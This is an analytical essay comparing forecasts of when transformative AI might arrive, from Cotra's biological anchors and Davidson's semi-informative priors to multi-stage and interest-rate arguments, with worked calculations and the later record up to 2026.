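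The 20-watt example seems decisive against the view that a machine becomes intelligent once it matches some quantity in the brain. Cotra's argument was less naive, because she combined the brain's size with evidence about how much computation it takes to train networks of different sizes. But she still relied on the brain to estimate how large the network should be, and nothing in machine learning in 2020 could confirm that estimate.

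### How much the inputs matter

In the worked example, making the requirement ten times larger delays the date by 2.6 years while spending is still growing, and by about 4.2 years once spending has reached its ceiling. The short- and long-horizon medians differ by a factor of 100,000, so uncertainty about the horizon alone can move the date by 13 to 21 years. The date also depends on the growth rates. If algorithmic progress halves the requirement every 16 months instead of every 30, the example gives about 2034.

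One early reader replaced each value in the spreadsheet with one he found more plausible and got a median of about 2030. A critic argued that if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, the forecaster must start with an intuition and then choose parameters to match it. The reader disagreed, saying that playing with the model had changed his intuitions.

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model amounted to assuming that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computing, would continue. If it continues for long enough, someone can eventually afford even enough computing to rerun evolution. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, objected that Cotra had used fixed values for the halving times instead of ranges, which he thought made the final distribution too narrow.

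I think these objections are right about how much confidence to place in the headline numbers, but they are also a reason to keep the model. A commenter on the draft compared the model to a climate model and pointed out that someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can raise the requirement and enter a trend for data collection. If one person gets 2030 and another gets 2060, they can find the input they disagree about, which they couldn't do by comparing survey answers.

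### Cotra's revision in 2022

Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved the dates in her 2020 draft considerably earlier, giving transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 and 60% by 2050. The odds for 2036 rose from 15:85 to 35:65, which implies that she judged what she had seen and worked out since 2020 to be about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

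The largest change was in what she thought a model would have to do. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it might be enough to automate most machine learning research. If building an AI scientist would otherwise take ten years, and this automation made the field ten times faster, it would take one year. Part of the rise from 15% to 35% therefore comes from requiring less of the first system, and depends on that system quickly leading to ones with the remaining abilities.

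The lower threshold also shortened the horizon. Cotra had given weight to long horizons mainly because she thought a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, and that developers might have to train this ability on many examples of slow learning. She had seen little evidence that such training was coming to require little computing power. But a model that writes machine learning code can learn from a vast amount of existing code, and might speed up research without learning anything new efficiently. So she gave explicit weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to about the size of a brain would be enough, with a horizon of about one second, compared with an average of 32 seconds for her original short-horizon anchor.

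Other changes were smaller. Deep learning had not stalled, and scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted. She had also underestimated the FLOP a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, and correcting this alone would move the worked example from 2037 to about 2035. She now expected profitable AI products to attract more research money and AI to do some of the research, so that progress would be faster than past trends implied.

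She found some reasons for later dates as well. Companies had been slower than she expected to turn language models into useful products. In 2022, DeepMind researchers working on the Chinchilla model also showed that the best amount of training data grows in proportion to a model's size, whereas she had assumed it grew more slowly. If a transformative model must be as large as a brain, it would therefore need more data and cost more to train than she had estimated. Some readers thought the finding should point to earlier dates instead, because the same research had shown developers how to get better results for the same money. They had a point, since the finding delays the date only if the model's size is held fixed, and the comparison with the brain was the only reason to hold it fixed.

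A commenter noticed something odd about the new probabilities. Between 2036 and 2040 they rise by 3.75 percentage points a year, and between 2040 and 2050 by only one. The oddity remains after allowing for the shrinking chance that transformative AI is still to come:

| Period | Cotra's cumulative probability | Implied yearly chance, if it has not yet happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2030 | 10% to 15% | 1.4% |
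| 2030 to 2036 | 15% to 35% | 4.4% |
| 2036 to 2040 | 35% to 50% | 6.4% |
| 2040 to 2050 | 50% to 60% | 2.2% |

Cotra replied that a fall was not necessarily a mistake. Spending was growing fast from a low base, which raised the chance each year, but it couldn't keep growing at that rate for decades. The commenter agreed, but said she would have to be very sure the slowdown would come right around 2040 to get such a sharp drop, because uncertainty about the timing should smooth the curve. Another reader pointed to the dip in the late 2020s, and Cotra admitted that 10% by 2026 looked a bit high and that she was tempted to move it to 2027 or 2028. She had described all the numbers as volatile, so it would be a mistake to read much into the year-by-year shape.

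### The assumptions and the record to 2026

Cotra's spending and price forecasts were close to Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Alexander makes this comparison in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using John Crox's 2025 review of a later version of the model. Cotra more or less foresaw the huge build-out of data centres, but she did not account for companies running each training job for longer.

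Her main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She had assumed that methods would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the measured figure was 3.0. Effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the methods, grew 10.7-fold a year rather than the expected 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the underestimate of algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of that gap.

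Cotra said in the draft that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the winning network of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, while nobody can yet work directly on reducing the computation needed to train a transformative model. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

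As a rough calculation, six years of 10.7-fold annual growth from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP would give about 5 × 10²⁹ in 2026, measured in FLOP used with 2020 methods. That is well past the lifetime anchor's median, so if today's systems aren't transformative, that anchor was too low. It is about 1/200 of the short-horizon median, which growth at the same rate would reach in a little over two years. Reaching the long-horizon median would take about five more years. While it lasts, this faster growth makes the choice of anchor matter much less than it did in Cotra's version. The calculation assumes that efficiency gains measured on existing tasks apply to a transformative model, an assumption Cotra distrusted.

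Nobody can check the anchors themselves in this way, because nobody will know what a transformative model requires until one exists. Alexander thinks the evidence already excludes a horizon of seconds, because AI systems can do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being AGI. But he confuses the length of the tasks a model can do with the length of the horizon it was trained on. If models trained mainly on next-word prediction can work for hours, short-horizon training can achieve more than Cotra first assumed. But that ability may come partly from training on longer problems, which developers now also do.

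Yudkowsky's forecast also has a mixed record. Alexander finds that no new paradigm has displaced deep learning, and that progress has stayed fairly smooth and measurable, as Cotra expected. But Yudkowsky had argued for earlier dates because either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better, and Alexander judges that deep learning is succeeding quickly.

The commenter who defended Bio Anchors in 2025 explains its late dates differently. He thinks Cotra's main omission was that AI would speed up AI research before transformative AI arrived, an effect that Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy added in a 2023 model. According to Alexander, that addition moved the median from 2053 to 2043, and it moved to 2030 when Crox substituted Epoch AI's measured growth rates. Alexander also argues that AI had barely begun to speed up its own development. If so, this effect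 can't explain much of the growth that Cotra missed between 2020 and 2025, and her assumption of slow algorithmic progress better explains the error so far.

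## 2021: estimates from the history of AI research alone

Cotra's estimate depends on how much computation a transformative model would need. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what a forecaster should believe without such knowledge. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and received one update a year from then on. Each update included the number of AI researchers, the amount of compute they used, and the fact that nobody had built AGI yet, but nothing about what AI systems could do.

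Davidson thought that, at the start of 2021, someone judging only from the history of AI research should see about an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, and he considered anything from 1% to 18% reasonable. He chose 2036 to allow comparison with Karnofsky's 2016 estimate. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Transformative AI may not require this much, so its probability should be somewhat higher.

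### The rule

Treat each year of AI research as a trial that either produces AGI or fails, with a fixed chance of success that nobody knows. The forecaster starts with a guess at this chance, the first-trial probability, and lowers it after every failure. Setting the guess at 1/*N* is like having seen *N* imaginary trials before research began, exactly one of which succeeded. (Davidson calls this one a virtual success.) After *n* real failures there have been *N* + *n* trials with one success, so:

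P(AGI next year) = 1/(*N* + *n*)

The chance that next year fails is therefore (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*). For AGI not to arrive in the next *m* years, all of them have to fail:

(*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*) × (*N* + *n*)/(*N* + *n* + 1) × … × (*N* + *n* + *m* − 2)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the rule:

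P(AGI within *m* years) = *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

By the end of 2020, AI research had gone 64 years without success, and 16 years remained until the end of 2036. With Davidson's preferred *N* of 300, the chance of success in those 16 years was 16/379, or about 4%. His overall figure of 8% is higher because he also counted the growth in researchers and compute.

Running the same formula from the end of 2026, with 70 failures and ten years left, gives 10/379, or about 2.6%. (This is a recalculation, not a figure he published.) The denominator stays the same because each year that passes moves from *m* to *n*. The estimate falls almost entirely because fewer years are left, since the chance for the next single year only drops from 1/364 to 1/370.

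### Choosing the first-trial probability

The rule generalises one that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only how often it has risen before. Laplace's version amounts to *N* = 2, which makes the chance of AGI by 2036 16/81, or 20%. But it implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Even with the same facts about AI, the ten-year figure drops to 83% if each trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if each lasts a month.

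Davidson argued that Laplace's rule goes wrong because it leaves out things that everyone knows. Someone who knew only that a building was a month old might expect it to stand for about another month, but anyone who has seen other buildings will expect it to last much longer. Similarly, people knew in 1956 that very ambitious research projects rarely succeed within a few years.

He therefore chose *N* by comparing AGI with other things that people have tried to do. With one virtual success, the chance of success within *N* − 1 years is initially 50%. If *N* = 300, the chance is 14% in the first 50 years and 25% in the first century.

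| Comparison class | First-trial probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | Most |
| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Some |
| Other high-impact technologies researchers were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

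For the class he trusted most, he listed 11 scientific and technological successes, which took a median of 75 years to complete. For example, physicists didn't know about the strong nuclear force in 1930 but had built an atomic bomb by 1945. Because the list leaves out failures, he also gave a cautious estimate to try to correct for this.

The class of technologies under development in 2020 is a check on the method. If researchers were pursuing about ten transformative technologies and each had a high yearly chance of success, the rule would predict far more breakthroughs than anyone expects. The data are best for the mathematical conjectures, but he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

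He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best single guess, and thought a reasonable person could read each class differently by a factor of three or more. The choice has a large effect on the result:

| *N* | AGI within 50 years, as seen in 1956 | AGI by 2036, from end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, from end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Laplace) | 98% | 20% | 12% |
| 50 | 51% | 12% | 8% |
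| 100 | 34% | 9% | 6% |
| 300 | 14% | 4% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Decades of failed attempts are not enough by themselves to make success soon very unlikely, though this is a common argument. Even if a forecaster starts with Laplace's wildly optimistic assumption, 64 failures only lower the chance by 2036 to 20%. To get near 1%, the forecaster has to start with *N* of about 1,000 or more, and then the failures barely change the estimate. A sceptic who relies only on this kind of evidence would therefore have had to think in 1956 that AGI would probably take many centuries.

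The start date matters less. With *N* = 300, counting from 2000 instead of 1956 raises the result from 4.2% to 4.8%. Counting from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers it to 0.2%, but only if every year counts equally. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period before 1956 amounted to 139 to 220 modern years, and the result was about 3%.

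With fewer virtual successes, the estimated yearly chance of success falls faster as failures accumulate. If the chance starts at 1/100, a hundred failures lower it to 1/200 with one virtual success and to 1/300 with half of one. For *N* = 300, using half a virtual success instead of one lowers the 2036 estimate only from 4.2% to 3.6%.

### Counting researchers and compute

A year in which the field doubles in size should presumably count for more than a year in which it stands still. In one variant, a trial is therefore a fixed percentage increase in all the research done so far. The number of researchers in the United States grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, and Davidson treated one year of growth at that rate as one trial. Published AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, so he counted roughly 2.6 trials a year. That makes 164 failures by 2020 and 41 more trials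 by 2036:

41/(300 + 164 + 41 − 1) = 41/504 ≈ 8%

This is twice the calendar-year result. Faster growth also adds past failures, which limits the gain. If growth is steady throughout, the result can't exceed 16/80, or 20%, however many trials there are a year.

He used percentage increases because he was unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort required. If every researcher-year counted equally, exponential growth in research effort would put most of the probability in a period of about twenty years, and someone with no idea how hard AGI is has no reason to favor such a period.

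In the other variant, a trial is a 20% increase in the compute used for the largest training run. Davidson got this figure by assuming that 1% more research is worth about 5% more compute. He based that on Hernandez and Brown's image-classification study, in which the compute needed halved about 5.5 times while total research effort, he estimated, doubled once. He assumed the price of compute would fall 100-fold by 2036 and the largest run would cost between $100 million and $100 billion. With *N* = 300, this gives a probability of 7% to 13%. He averaged this result with versions based on biological anchors, some of which ignore all failures from before computers could rival the brain, and got 15%.

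| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

To combine them, he gave each variant an initial weight of 30% and left 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusted the weights for the failures up to 2020, reducing the weight of any variant that had implied a high chance of AGI by then. For example, if someone starts with equal confidence in *N* = 10, 100 and 1,000, the weight on *N* = 10 falls from a third to about 7% after 64 failures. The combined chance by 2036 is then 5.4%, compared with 9.5% with fixed weights.

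His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. The low estimate of 1% for 2036 combines *N* = 1,000 with no weight on compute and a 20% initial chance that AGI is impossible. The high estimate of 18% combines *N* = 100 with most of the weight on a late start date and a $100 billion training run. He set the weights by intuition, so the range reflects how much his judgements could reasonably vary and has no formal statistical meaning.

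### Growth in compute since 2020

The compute variant can be updated using later growth in compute. The growth figures that Alexander used to check Cotra's forecast imply that the compute in the largest training runs grew about 3.6-fold a year, not counting better methods. If that rate held through 2026, the largest run grew about 2,000-fold in six years. Davidson's conservative assumption was roughly that much growth over the full sixteen years to 2036.

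These figures are again a recalculation, with *N* = 300 and without the biological anchors. Growth from one dollar's worth of compute in 1956 to GPT-3 amounts to about 223 trials, and the six years since add about 42, making 265 failures. Ten more years at the same rate would add 70 trials, which gives a probability of 70/634, or 11%. But that would require the largest training run to grow more than 300,000-fold, which would be unaffordable if chip prices fall at anything like the rate Cotra assumed. With half as many trials a year, the probability is about 6%.

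The compute variant now gives about 6%, close to the 7% it gave in 2021 under the conservative assumption, because fast growth in compute has roughly made up for six of the sixteen years passing without AGI. The 6% assumes that this growth continues. If the largest training run never got any bigger, the variant would give no chance of AGI, because it treats growth in compute as the only source of progress.

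### A fixed chance for every trial

Davidson accepted that AI research isn't a series of independent trials with the same chance of success. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because too many earlier steps were missing. He discusses this most fully in his reply to a review by Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. Reviewers also suggested other comparison classes, and he agreed that different authors would have reached somewhat different probabilities.

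To test how much the assumption matters, he supposed that AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty. He kept the chance of AGI in the first century of research at about 25%. The estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred, because the extra requirements make AGI less likely in the early decades and more likely in later ones.

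That result holds only for a forecaster who has no idea how many achievements are still missing in 2020, and so must allow that it could be just one. Suppose instead that they know how many are missing, that people have worked on each since 1956, and that success at one is no evidence of how hard the others are. Even with Laplace's optimistic starting point for each, the chance of achieving them all by 2036 is 20% if one is missing, 4% if two are, and 0.8% if three are.

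The number of unsolved problems and the extent to which they share solutions therefore matter far more than the shape of the probability curve. Karnofsky's advisers had tried to determine both in 2016 with their list of open problems. If one general method solves several problems together, the independence assumption fails and the low figures no longer follow.

### Leaving out what AI systems can do

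Critics can fairly object that the method discards the most informative evidence, which is evidence about how close AI is to AGI. Davidson conceded that for some people this is the most important evidence. But he replied that judgements about the remaining steps are difficult and may be wrong, so it helps to have a starting point that doesn't depend on them. Someone who starts at 5% can then ask whether the other evidence supports a higher or lower estimate.

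His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6% when he assumed that the state of the field in 2020 ruled out AGI before the end of 2025. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he reports that ruling it out until the end of 2028 roughly halves the probability. The expert surveys and Cotra's draft were reasons to adjust upward, since both gave higher probabilities than his.

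The reply was more persuasive in 2021 than it is in 2026. The isolated person would have become less confident about AGI with each update through the end of 2025, because AGI by Davidson's definition had still not arrived. Cotra could see what the systems were doing, and she more than doubled her probability for 2036 in two years. A forecaster who gives much weight to the isolated person's view today has to explain why a decade of results in language, programming and mathematics should have so little effect on the estimate.

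### Whether this century is too special

A related doubt is that transformative AI by 2036 would make this one of the most important centuries in history. Farming began about a hundred centuries ago, and people may be around for thousands more. If every century were equally likely to be the most important, the chance that it is this one would be well below 1%.

Karnofsky replied in essays from 2021 that this century is already very unusual. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for only about two centuries, after thousands of years of far slower growth. The present rate also can't last long by historical standards. After 8,200 years of 2% annual growth, the economy would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size, a multiple greater than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Growth has also sped up over the long run, so a further acceleration would fit the pattern.

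The evidence for another acceleration is mixed. Open Philanthropy's full report cites several models that extrapolate from the long history of world output and predict much faster growth this century. It also notes that American output per person has grown at a very steady rate for 150 years, which is a reason to doubt those predictions.

Davidson compared AI with two earlier transformations, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He assumed that a transformation is twice as likely in a year when technology improves by 2% as in a year when it improves by 1%, rather than equally likely in each of the past 10,000 years. Since most technological progress is recent, the chance for 1957 comes out between 1/130 and 1/40, or roughly 0.8% to 2.5%.

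His assumption is more sensible, because new technologies come from research and there is far more research now than in the Bronze Age. It removes the main reason to think a transformation this century is extremely unlikely. But the figure covers every kind of transformative technology, so it is only an upper bound for AI. And if the period of fast growth lasts several centuries, the next great transition could easily come well after 2036.

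## 2023: arguments for a probability near zero, and the replies

By 2023, most published methods put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 between a few percent and a third. Two arguments from that year imply a probability much closer to zero. The first is based on multiplying together the chances of all the events that would have to happen. The second is that low interest rates suggest investors don't expect transformative AI that soon.

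### Ten steps to cheap AGI

Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest included the question of how likely AGI was by 2043. The judges' answers ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) answered 0.4% in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI, and both thought transformative AGI rather likely by 2100.

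Their figure depends on a demanding definition. The contest asked about AI that could quickly learn nearly all valuable tasks and do them at roughly human cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean systems already working at scale by 2043 for under $25 an hour, with any robot bodies and a share of the training cost included in that price. They meant $25 to be generous, since 90% of the world's workers earn less. An AI with human-level intelligence that wrote best-sellers and advised governments wouldn't count if it cost too much to use widely.

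They listed ten things that would all have to happen. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns skills faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
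| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

For the algorithms, they looked at how researchers had fared on tasks that should be far easier than AGI. Biologists had mapped all 302 neurons of a nematode worm, but after a decade of work nobody could make a simulated worm crawl or eat. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five or perhaps ten years, but seven years later there was a worldwide shortage of radiologists.

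The learning step requires AI to learn skilled work faster than people do. People take 20 to 30 years, and much of that learning has to happen in order because each attempt builds on the last. An AI that learned at the same pace would therefore be ready too late for 2043. Developers would need a shortcut, such as realistic simulations, very large sets of recordings of people at work, or many copies of a model that pool their experience.

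The lowest probability is for running costs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, far more than Cotra had assumed, and that matching it on 2023 chips would cost about $1 million an hour. Reducing that to $25 an hour would take a 40,000-fold improvement. They expected chips to improve by a factor of 100 at most, so the rest would have to come from AI that needs less computation than a brain. They were 80% confident that the true requirement was within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's, in either direction. If that uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and chips improve 30-fold, the chance of getting below $25 an hour is about 16%, which matches their figure. If the brain performs a thousand times less computation than they thought, the same calculation gives 48%.

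### The objection to multiplying many stages

Multiplying many probabilities together gives a low answer almost whatever the subject. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, ten at 80% give 11%, and ten at 70% give 3%. Few people like to say 95% about anything uncertain, so they hedge a little at every step and end up implying great confidence that the final outcome won't happen. Forecasters sometimes call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

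People also tend to underestimate how much one success should raise their confidence in the next. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be easy, with each of ten steps having a 90% chance, or hard, with each having a 10% chance. Each step considered alone then has a 50% chance, and multiplying the ten chances together gives about 0.1%. The correct answer is about 17%, because success at one step is evidence that AGI is easy. After the first step succeeds, for example, the chance of the second rises to 82%. A list of steps can also leave out alternative routes. If developers can achieve a step in two independent ways, each with a 40% chance, the step has a 64% chance.

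Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated these criticisms and admitted that any framework of this kind is "almost fated to produce low odds." They kept the steps generic to allow for different routes to AGI. Their one rigid assumption was that AGI by 2043 would run on semiconductor chips from expensive factories. They also tried to make the probabilities properly conditional, for example by assuming that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than the world of 2023. They pointed out that some of the correlations lower the final probability, because governments and workers who can see AGI coming are more likely to regulate it or go to war over it.

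That answers the charge of carelessness, but two of the dependencies are hard to judge by intuition. Running costs and the number of chips required both depend on how much computation an AGI needs, so someone who assumes success on cost should be noticeably more optimistic about production. Quick success on the early steps should also raise the later probabilities, because if the technical steps succeed by 2033, there are ten years rather than twenty in which a war or pandemic could derail progress.

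Still, changing a few of the numbers doesn't bring the result anywhere near the judges' range:

| Change | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| No risk of derailment | 1.1% |
| Running costs raised to 50% | 1.2% |
| Running costs to 50%, learning to 80% | 2.5% |
| Running costs to 50%, learning and algorithms to 80% | 3.3% |
| Original numbers, without the cost, robot and production steps | 9% |

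The last row changes the event to something closer to Karnofsky's science description, which an AI could meet without doing manual work or costing less than $25 an hour. Leaving those three steps out altogether is too generous, since even an AI scientist needs laboratory equipment and a bearable price. But it shows that most of the distance between 0.4% and Karnofsky's 10% comes from the definition. (2036 is also seven years earlier than 2043, so on their reasoning the chance by then must be lower.)

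Events since 2023 have tested the learning step most. Developers have trained language models to program and do mathematics at a high level, and it didn't take them decades. 40% now looks too low for that kind of work, but more reasonable for jobs that leave few records, such as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's example of a summer camp counsellor. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, which weakens one of their examples, but robots in general have improved more slowly than software.

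Nobody can check the cost of running an AGI before one exists, but an estimate that starts from language models is much lower than one that starts from the brain. In the comments on a 2023 discussion of timelines, one reader scaled up the price of using GPT-4 to estimate that a human-level successor would cost about $200 an hour, and a reply lowered this to about $15. Both figures are rough guesses, but they are thousands of times lower than $1 million.

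None of the five derailments has stopped the field so far, but this is only weak evidence against the paper's estimates. If the risk were spread evenly over twenty years, those estimates would give an 86% chance of getting through the first three years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also expected most of the risk to come later, as AGI drew near.

### What low interest rates imply

In *AGI and the EMH*, posted in January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish looked for evidence about timelines in financial markets rather than in the technology. They asked what interest rates would be if investors expected transformative AI. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that market prices already reflect all public information.

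Consider someone deciding whether to lend one more dollar for a year at a real interest rate *r*, meaning the rate after inflation. They give up a dollar of spending now and get back 1 + *r* next year, if they are alive to spend it. An extra dollar is also worth less to them if they have become richer. Economists usually assume that its value falls in proportion to consumption raised to the power σ. If *g* is the growth of consumption, *p* the chance of extinction during the year and ρ ordinary impatience, the lender is indifferent when:

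1 = (1 + *r*) × (1 − *p*) / [(1 + ρ) × (1 + *g*)^σ]

For small values this becomes *r* ≈ ρ + σ*g* + *p*. Both fast growth and a risk of extinction make people less willing to save, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. With σ = 1, ρ = 1% and no extinction risk, growth of 2% a year implies a real rate of about 3%, and growth of 30% implies about 31%. With no growth, no impatience and a 50% chance of extinction within the year, the rate would be 100%, because to break even the lender needs two dollars back for each dollar lent in the half of cases where anyone survives.

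Long-term interest rates depend on the probability of transformative AI over all the years until a bond matures. Soon after transformative AI arrives, money from an old bond is worth very little to its owner, because the owner is either dead or far richer. If there is a chance *P* of this happening well before the bond matures in *n* years, its yearly return has to rise by roughly −ln(1 − *P*)/*n*. Cotra's 2022 probabilities, as Chow and colleagues smoothed them, amount to about 63% over thirty years, which gives a rise of 3.3 percentage points. Their full model assumes that transformative AI brings a 15% chance of extinction and, if people survive, 30% annual growth. It gives nearly the same rise, from 2.8% to 5.9%.

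| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The actual 30-year real rate in the United States ended 2022 at 1.6%, after averaging 0.7% over the year. Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond in 2021 at a real yield of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues also found that, in four countries with inflation-linked bonds, higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years, though this evidence is weaker than it looks because the periods overlap. They concluded that investors were decisively rejecting transformative AI within ten years and did not consider it especially likely within 30 to 50 years. If market prices were wrong, investors could make about $1 trillion by betting that rates would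 rise.

The argument is much stronger against high probabilities than low ones. Under the model's pattern of yearly chances, a 10% chance by 2036 implies about 17% by 2043, which would add about one percentage point to the 30-year rate. That is less than the model's own error, since it predicts a rate 1.2 points too high even when the chance of transformative AI is zero. It is also less than the two-point rise in real rates during 2022, which was probably caused by inflation, war and monetary policy. So even if every assumption holds, the bond market can provide strong evidence against a 50% chance by 2032 but very little against Karnofsky's 10%.

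### Whether investors would bet on it

Critics replied that low interest rates are weak evidence of what well-informed investors believe. A forum post titled *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* argues that a bet on transformative AI ties up investors' money until it is useless to them, because by then they are dead or too rich to care. A sensible believer would spend more instead, and one person's spending doesn't move interest rates. A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the original argument, added that no financial analyst earns anything by finding out whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 10%. Others doubted that enough investors held the belief, and guessed that less than $1 trillion of capital was behind it, too little to outweigh everyone else.

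Chow and colleagues' partial answer was that the bet pays if other investors change their minds before the end. It can fail if rates first move the other way and the investor can't afford to hold the position, or if AI goes from unconvincing to catastrophic almost overnight. Someone who expects an overnight catastrophe can still borrow cheaply and spend the money now. But this shows only that a believer can benefit, and the market price won't move much unless many people with a lot of money do the same.

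Another problem is that AI might not raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) says that economic growth "is not really one thing." If AI mainly gave people longer lives, for instance, they would have a reason to save more. Two models by the economist Caleb Maresca give opposite results. In Maresca (2025), households that expect transformative AI compete to build up wealth beforehand, which could push rates up well before any breakthrough. In his later model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth jumps from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The gains go mostly to people who own shares and other risky assets, while the households that determine the price of safe bonds expect to consume less.

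Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tested the link by measuring how bond yields moved around major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. It remained when they dropped any one, two or three releases from the analysis.

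That is the opposite of what the simple theory predicts for good news about AI. If the theory is right about what moves rates, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. It would be odd for investors to expect slower growth after seeing a better model, unless they think AI will disappoint or harm most consumers. Maresca's later model avoids that conclusion. Kung and Paron also avoid it in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. They think growth from AI would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, so investors would accept a lower return.

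Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell from their data which of these explanations is right. Yields also didn't rise after the disappointing releases, and none of the explanations directly accounts for this. In a follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren found that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download. Investors therefore seem to respond to who will profit from AI as well as to how capable it is.

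These results weaken the 2023 argument considerably. If good news about AI can lower yields, low yields don't show that investors have ruled out transformative AI. The argument still has some force against the most extreme scenarios, in which nearly everyone soon becomes rich or dies, because the later models mostly rely on unequal gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Halperin co-wrote, studies the mechanism behind such scenarios. It finds that AI's contribution to AI research is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but doesn't rule one out in the near future.

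### Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil

In late 2023 three forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI), Cotra, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, held a three-hour written discussion to find out why they disagreed. In *AI Timelines* (2023), they discussed when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs of that time. Kokotajlo's median was four years away (2027), Cotra's 13 (2036) and Erdil's 40 (about 2063). This milestone requires no robots and no actual replacement of workers, so it is much easier to reach than the one Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered.

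Kokotajlo and Cotra both started from the method of her 2020 report, but his estimate of the training compute required was several orders of magnitude lower. He no longer trusted the comparison with the brain, and he thought that a little training on long tasks would be enough. For example, developers might combine 100 trillion predictions that each take about a second with 100 million tasks that each take a million seconds (about twelve days). Each part comes to roughly 10¹⁴ seconds of experience, so the long tasks only double the total. If every data point had to be that long, training would take about a million times as much.

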